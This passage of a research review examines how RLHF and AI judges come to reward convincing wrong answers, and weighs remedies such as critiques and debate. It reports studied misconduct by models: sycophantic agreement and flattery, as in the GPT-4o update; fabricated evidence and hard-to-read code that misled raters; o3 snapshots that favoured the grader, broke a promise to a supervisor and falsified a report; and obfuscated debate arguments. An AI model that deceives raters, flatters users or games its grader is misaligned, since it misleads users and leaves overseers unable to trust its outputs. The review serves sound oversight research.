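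The exponential in M₁ and M₀ gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so neither is an ordinary average. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of those score 0 while 5% are very persuasive and score 4. The agreeing answers average only 0.2. Weaker training, with τ at 2, reduces their share from 50% to 44%. Stronger training, with τ at 0.5, raises it to 95%, and nearly all of that share comes from the few persuasive answers. A developer who tested weak training and found it harmless could therefore be wrong to assume the same of stronger training.

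Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters. When training is weak, its effect depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can favor correction even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where its error is obvious, it wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, slightly in favor of correction. A few errors that raters catch almost every time can thus offset a mild bias toward agreement on many others.

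To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they told a language model to endorse the mistake in 64 replies and correct it in another 64. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

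They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where agreeing with the mistake earned a higher reward, the model agreed more often as the number of replies grew, and on the other prompts it agreed less often. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority, which a developer would miss by looking only at the average.

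Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. For a single prompt, the penalty is τ × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if training would not increase agreement. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test the penalty. It applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for known misconceptions but much harder for questions on which raters are unsure.

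### Training models and testing them on people

Wen and colleagues, who ran the Belphin experiment, tested whether RLHF teaches a model to mislead the people who judge it. They used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the first, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had established which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote short programs to solve competition problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

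The models were small ones from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 for the stories and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Wen and colleagues first trained each to imitate human answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- For the stories, a task-specific reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments.
- A general reward model, also for the stories, had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
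- For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The last reward imitated raters in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between raters (0.63) and above that between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the story answers and 20 to judge the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model. That left 35 story raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and ten program raters, all students with Python experience. Raters had three minutes for a story and ten for a program, and could write and run their own tests on the programs. They saw answers from before and after training without knowing which was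 which, and never judged the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | False approvals, before and after | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

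Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their answers more often. The false approval rates come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

If accuracy did not change at all, the additional approvals went almost entirely to wrong answers. On that assumption, the share of answers that were wrong and approved rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three settings, while the share that were correct and approved changed by about −5, +1 and 0. If raters had only become readier to approve, they would have approved more correct answers too. Their discrimination (d′) must therefore have fallen, because training made wrong answers more convincing without doing the same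 for correct ones.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters did not cause the result. With only ten raters, though, the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). Raters also did not try less hard after training. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

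### How the errors became harder to see

The story model also made up evidence before training, but the quotations it invented were often irrelevant or supported the other answer. After training, its made-up evidence fit the argument. For a question about open-access publishing, it invented a passage full of economic statistics, and the rater accepted the wrong answer because of them. The model also stopped contradicting itself. Before training, it sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which raters caught easily.

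The programs changed in a similar way. Incorrect programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure let the rater find the mistake. The trained model was also less likely to make the kind of error raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

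Wen and colleagues then trained models with the true answers as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the other rewards. On the stories, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. So whether reinforcement learning misleads people depends on what it rewards.

The errors were also hard to detect automatically. A method that uses a model's internal activations had identified bad code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to their own models, it did little better than guessing.

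### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment but came to doubt it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they ran the original code on the story task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

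The code turned out to cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 89% of the shortened training stories no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. With the full stories, GPT-4o got 95% of the training questions right. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and could raise its reward only by defending the guess well.

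The reward models could not correct it, because they saw only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the story. A reward model with those inputs can learn which arguments sound right, but it cannot check a quotation. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but a reader would have been unlikely to notice the problem, because the same table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw the beginning of it.

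Chandna and colleagues fixed the setup by giving both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 so that the model could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the stories to learn to answer correctly. But they had defined exploiting the reward as accuracy falling while the reward rose, and that no longer happened. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the exploitation entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline,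 and they did not test these two changes separately.

They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters struggled to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

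### What they did not rerun, and the reply

The re-examination covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, partly because each long-story run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They argue that the task-specific reward model would have the same fault, since it also lacked the story.

More importantly, the human study was not repeated with the repaired model, so nobody has measured whether people find its remaining errors more convincing. A model can become more accurate while its errors become more convincing, as the worked example shows. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from about 24% to 20%, because the repaired model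 makes fewer errors. But a person who met an error would be much less likely to reject it.

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues with their online post. Wen and colleagues say the reward models' flaws were intentional, because the experiment was meant to simulate flawed supervision. They argue that withholding the story from the reward model was realistic, since a person with little time cannot check a long article either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They never instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they still regard the effect on human raters as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

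The reply defends limiting what the reward model sees better than it defends limiting what the language model sees. Real raters often judge without checking the source, so a reward model that cannot check it is a fair, if extreme, imitation of them. But the raters in Wen's own study had the story in front of them for three minutes, and the judges in the earlier work that the reply cites had aids such as debates and verified quotations. Hiding most of the story from the language model is harder to defend, because it simulates a model that usually has less information than its raters could find, while the main worry about RLHF concerns models that have more.

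The results from human raters still hold. Chandna and colleagues did not dispute that raters approved many more wrong answers after training, even though the models had learned from an automatic score and never received a reward from those raters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make errors considerably more convincing when the model cannot answer a question and the reward model cannot check it. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, and the increase of about 24 points should not be used as an estimate. The missing text affects the programming result less, but that result depends on ten raters.

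Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk. They write that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The best-known commercial case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

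OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Adding a new signal can make training favor flattery even though the main reward still favors candor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If only the main reward counts and τ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the candid reply by about 7. If the two signals each get half the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points higher overall, and training multiplies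 its odds by about 1.6.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to confirm this. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. A developer who trains on ratings needs another measure to find what the ratings miss, and in this case only the testers' unease pointed to the problem.

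This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. The case also concerns agreement and emotional support more than convincing factual errors. The feedback came from users judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suspect that these users reward agreement more than independent raters would, because people often believe the mistakes in their own prompts. They did not test this, though it fits the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters.

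OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking its release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery, which people can tire of, but it would do less about convincing factual errors, since users who never discover them may stay satisfied.

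### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the examples so far, training makes certain kinds of answer more common. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader (here, the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards and doing that. It would then adapt to a new grader without further training on that grader's scores.

This is difficult to observe because a model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models had learned about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style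 of code and users preferred the opposite style; the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model gives the grader more weight than the users.

The contrast is necessary because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In other versions, the conflict was between the grader and either OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

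Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader more strongly. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

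They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
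|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about as often before it was fine-tuned on any documents. So the documents that said only the leadership wanted honesty had little effect, while those that said the grader wanted it made a usually dishonest model honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

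Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader's preferences more. In one comparison using a coding style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training method extensively before the test worked reliably, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret. The graders were automated, so the study does not show that human raters' mistakes produce this behavior.

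A model that has learned to adapt to its grader will give correct answers when the grader can check them and convincing ones otherwise. Correcting raters' errors on one set of questions might then teach the model only which answers raters can check. Its answers to those questions would improve, but its answers to questions raters still could not check might remain as misleading as before.

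## Whether AI judges resist plausible explanations better

Models now do much of the grading. A human rater who spends three minutes on each answer grades about 20 an hour, and would need 15 minutes just to read one of the stories in Wen's experiment. A model can read the story in seconds, and developers can use models to grade millions of answers.

AI judges might tell correct answers from plausible ones better than human raters do. An AI judge doesn't lose money by checking slowly, and it may know more about the subject. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave their own answers separated right from wrong much better than people could by reading the explanations. A judge that used such knowledge should have a higher d′ (discrimination) than a rater. But models learn from human writing, and often from raters' verdicts, so they may also have learned to treat a fluent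 explanation as a sign of a good answer.

### Fourteen judges and an image

Cai and colleagues tested 14 AI judges on questions about images such as medical scans and charts. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two favorable verdicts counted as approval. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all 180 answers, 84 of them correct and 96 wrong. The judges had no answer key, so they had to look at the image.

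The answers stayed the same throughout, and only the text beside them changed. One question asked which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per capita, and the answer was Ethiopia. In a plain justification, written after the answer was fixed, GPT-5.4 mini explained that Pakistan's line was the lowest and Ethiopia's was just above it. Other versions used the reasoning trace the model had produced along with its answer, or a rewrite meant to be persuasive. The averages for the 14 judges were:

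| Text beside the answer | Correct answers approved (H) | Wrong answers approved (F) | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 87.4% | 70.1% | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Empty explanation | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Explanation of a different answer | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

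With an ordinary justification, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%. Their acceptance threshold (c) dropped by about 0.4, while changes in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) were too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also approved more correct answers. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification.

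Adding plain justifications to this set of answers raises the overall approval rate from about 67% to 78%, although the answers themselves don't change.

The judges also reversed verdicts they had seemed sure of, approving 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when those answers came with a plausible explanation. Some of these reversals are noise, since judges also approved 10% of such answers when the explanation was empty.

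### What moves the judges

The empty explanations referred to "key visual elements" and "salient features" but contained nothing specific to the question. They made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of text alone did not cause the leniency. The mismatched explanations were reasoning traces for other questions in the same field. The answer about GDP, for example, came with an argument about disease in Tajikistan. With these explanations, all 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers.

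The judges were told to use the image to decide whether the answer was correct. A mismatched explanation doesn't change whether the answer is correct, but it affected their verdicts more than any of the plausible explanations did. The judges seem to have treated the fit between the answer and the argument as evidence about the answer, which would explain why a relevant argument for a wrong answer helped that answer so much.

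The judges did use the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with blank ones for 11 of the judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. But visual evidence could also mislead the judges. In a separate test on finding objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. A red box around the object named in the answer lowered this to 50.3%. The box showed a real object, but not the one the question asked about. Similarly, the quotations about the Belphins were real but supported the wrong conclusion.

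Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered about 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, and 77% when shown a persuasive one. The judge Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 percentage points when it saw the explanations.

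In the main test, explanations raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into a single text. Answers and explanations usually appear that way in ordinary use, so the main test may understate the effect there.

People in Kim's experiment also became more willing to agree when an answer came with an explanation, without a clear change in d′. But they were answering factual questions without an image, and the people in Cai's study only checked the quality of the materials, so the two experiments can't show whether people or AI judges are easier to sway.

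### The two exceptions

Explanations affected the eight open models most, lowering their rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points on average. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its threshold rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the text was a plausible argument or empty, and mismatched explanations affected it less than they affected any other judge. It was also the best of the commercial judges at telling correct answers from wrong ones without an explanation, with a d′ of about 1.6, calculated for this report from the published rates.

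GPT-5.6 Luna started out much worse, with a d′ of about 0.2. Plain justifications raised this by 0.50, but empty explanations also raised it by 0.29, so the content of the arguments can explain only part of the gain. In the test with photographs of objects, plausible explanations misled Luna as they did the other judges.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage because it was allowed more reasoning. The researchers set every judge's reasoning to the lowest level available, which was "low" for this model, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. This could matter a great deal, since Cai and colleagues had removed every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong when it could reason at length. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered only 59% of the remaining questions correctly, and as a judge it approved 65% of the wrong answers even before it saw any explanations.

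More reasoning would probably make the judges more accurate, but it might not stop explanations from swaying them. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 when the judges used other rating scales or were asked to reason before giving a verdict.

### Warnings and solving the problem first

Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions of ten judges who saw persuasive explanations. One of the two versions that worked best told the judge to be conservative about accepting the answer, and the other told it to work out its own answer before checking the one it was given. Other versions warned that the explanation might bias the judge, warned that it might be persuasive, or asked the judge to summarize it first.

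The conservative instruction increased the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and solving first increased it by 13%. All 14 judges averaged a 30% rejection rate with persuasive explanations. Relative to that average, these increases would bring the rate to about 37% and 34%, still below the 42% without any explanation. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 23 points but lowered another's by 1 point.

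This was not a fair test of asking the judge to solve the problem first. The instructions still required the judge to output only its verdict, and most judges had little or no hidden reasoning in which to work out an answer. The result is weak evidence about judges that solve the whole problem before they see the explanation.

### Judging research proposals

Many of the answers that developers most want to rate can't be checked against an answer key. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, directly compares models with people on such answers. A model sees two proposals for AI safety research and has to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred.

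Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They had about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points apart. Other researchers, who had not taken part in that discussion, scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time.

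The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. All the other models, including Claude Opus 5, one of the newest tested, scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model's score could easily be off by 10 points, so Fable 5's lead may be partly luck.

Some of the models' errors came from features unrelated to quality. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, although both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' results by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but it was the only model to improve in both of the formats that Baig and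 colleagues tried.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. About a sixth of their disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal, while others reflected different values or different expectations about what would work. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the setup did not provide enough resources to form a considered opinion.

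Another comparison on research proposals, *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), also found that AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking than individual human reviewers did. An AI judge could give scores close to the panel's average and still rank the proposals differently, including when it rated them for correctness and soundness. The AI judges came closest to the human reviewers on detail and clarity, and did less well on novelty and feasibility. A developer who compared only average scores would miss the difference in ranking, and training that favors one answer over another depends on the ranking.

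### Judging its own work

An AI judge may also favor text that it wrote itself. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a hiring experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

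On factual questions, an AI judge may favor its own answers without recognizing them as its own. A commenter on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that judging an answer partly means answering the question again and comparing the results. Two copies of the same model tend to give the same answer, so one will approve the other's mistakes. The commenter notes that the same would happen if one person answered twice.

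Cai's data fit this account. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the 14 judges, had written the answers. When shown no explanations, it approved 82% of the wrong answers, more than any other judge. But it rejected 80% of the answers it had made wrong on purpose, close to the average of 84%. Most of the mistakes it missed were ones it had made unintentionally. Those questions were also harder, and other judges did worse on them too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

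### Human and algorithmic sources

AI judges can also respond to who supposedly made a claim, but the trust they report in a source poorly predicts their behavior. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* tested eight models, mostly 2024 versions. Asked to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, all eight rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

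The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%. Each was the better one in half of the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on each equally often. The models favored the algorithm on all six tasks. They chose it 70% of the time for predicting students' performance and 53% of the time for diagnosing heart disease, where they chose the human expert 35% of the time and neither the rest of the time.

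This is roughly the reverse of what Dietvorst found in people, who became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing its record. The comparison is loose, because Dietvorst's participants usually chose between the algorithm and their own predictions. Asking a model about its bias can mislead a developer about the direction of that bias. An AI judge that expresses more trust in people might still favor answers labeled as AI-generated, although the experiment tested only predictions, not written arguments.

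### Whether people and AI judges miss the same errors

A developer could use an AI judge to check the answers that a rater approves. How much this helps depends on how often the two miss the same errors. Suppose each approves half of all wrong answers. Then 25% of the wrong answers get past both if their mistakes are independent, and 50% do if they make exactly the same mistakes.

The rater and the AI judge will make overlapping mistakes if convincing explanations sway both. Suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing, and the rater and the judge each approve 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each approves half of the wrong answers overall, but 34% get past both, compared with 25% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training made every wrong answer convincing, 64% would get past both.

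No experiment described here measured, error by error, whether people and AI judges miss the same errors, but indirect evidence suggests that the same kinds are hard for both. In Park's experiment, both people and AI models noticed missing steps less often than contradictions. In Sharma's, crowdworkers and a reward model both became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

A person and a model can miss errors at the same rate without missing the same ones. If each overlooks 60% of missing steps, both will overlook 36% if their mistakes are independent, but the overlap could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To measure it, an experimenter would have to give both the same answers and record each verdict.

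TASTE suggests that some of the models' mistakes differ from people's, since the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. A second judge that makes different mistakes is useful only if it can also tell good work from bad, and most of the models in TASTE did no better than guessing.

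## Ways to make correctness easier to judge

A good remedy would make raters better at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones (a higher d′) instead of only making them stricter. Most proposals try to do this by giving raters something specific to check.

### Critiques

A developer can have a second model write a critique that points out possible faults in an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues in which critiques helped people find flaws in model-written summaries and code. But critiques can also describe problems that do not exist.

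The harm from these false alarms depends on what the rater does with them. Take a rater who approves 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones without help. With invented numbers, suppose that a good critic objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, and that a useless critic objects to 40% of each. If the objections are unrelated to the rater's own mistakes, the results are:

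| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Good critic, rater always gives in | 62% | 12% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Good critic, rater dismisses false objections | 69% | 12% | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| Useless critic, rater always gives in | 41% | 19% | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The useless critic makes the rater stricter and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It cuts false approvals by more than a third, so a developer who counted only those errors would think it was working.

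Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on AI judges. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In the baseline condition, the strong model also argued for its own solution. In the other condition, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and gave its reasons.

The critic helped the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in three of the five pairs of models. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected stayed about the same. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. These critics were no better than the judges at telling right from wrong, and the judges checked solutions much less often after reading the critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence instead of testing it. Both problems occurred in both pairs,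 so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable improvement. No people took part as judges, and a rater who is short of time might be even more inclined to accept the critic's claims without checking them. Critics may also struggle to keep up with the models they criticize. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders's finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to critique.

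### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Supporters hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, models trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judge had to answer a question about a science fiction story without reading it. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge talked to one person, who had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%)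 than with consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers.

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have believed the honest ones about 88% of the time, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well judges told the two apart) of 1.4. A judge with that d′ who heard a separate argument for each answer and picked the more convincing one would be right about 84% of the time, as judges were in the debates. This rough calculation suggests that hearing both sides may have mattered more than the debaters' replies to each other, which would fit Elasky's finding about critiques.

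*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and stronger AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. A more persuasive consultant can make a wrong answer seem more plausible, and no one argues for the correct one. In a debate, both sides argue more persuasively, which in this experiment helped the correct answer more.

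Judges in both experiments could trust the quotations they were given. If a debater defended a wrong answer with cherry-picked quotations, like the ones about the Belphins, the opponent could quote the passages that the debater had left out. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Newer experiments use questions that people may already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI advisors argued opposite sides, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with only one advisor. The published version adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more (up to 15.2 points) than skeptics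 who had started out wrong (4.7 points).

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it only from 51.3% to 48.8%.

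The debate group's accuracy rose partly because it started low, at 41%. A debate that only confused these judges into guessing would have raised it to 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so their final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, and their 9-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the people who judged a debate before discussing it in a group, which gives a combined accuracy of 61.3%.

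Rhetoric can also sway the judge of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to information introduced early on. These changes shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulated side, and 48% of them chose it, compared with 63% of those who could not identify it.

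The rewriting helped the true side about as often as the false one, so it may not have reduced accuracy. But a model rewarded for winning would learn to use such tricks on either side. If both debaters used them equally well, the effects might largely cancel. The 8.6 points may also overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models.

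They also report that participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the gap may have arisen because two of the stories were harder, rather than because of the order. About half of all verdicts were wrong. Participants whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing raters toward evidence they can check may therefore help, although these participants may just have been better judges.

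### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debater can refute a false argument only by finding the mistake in it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates about physics problems, dishonest debaters could often prevent this by building long arguments in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither knew which step contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

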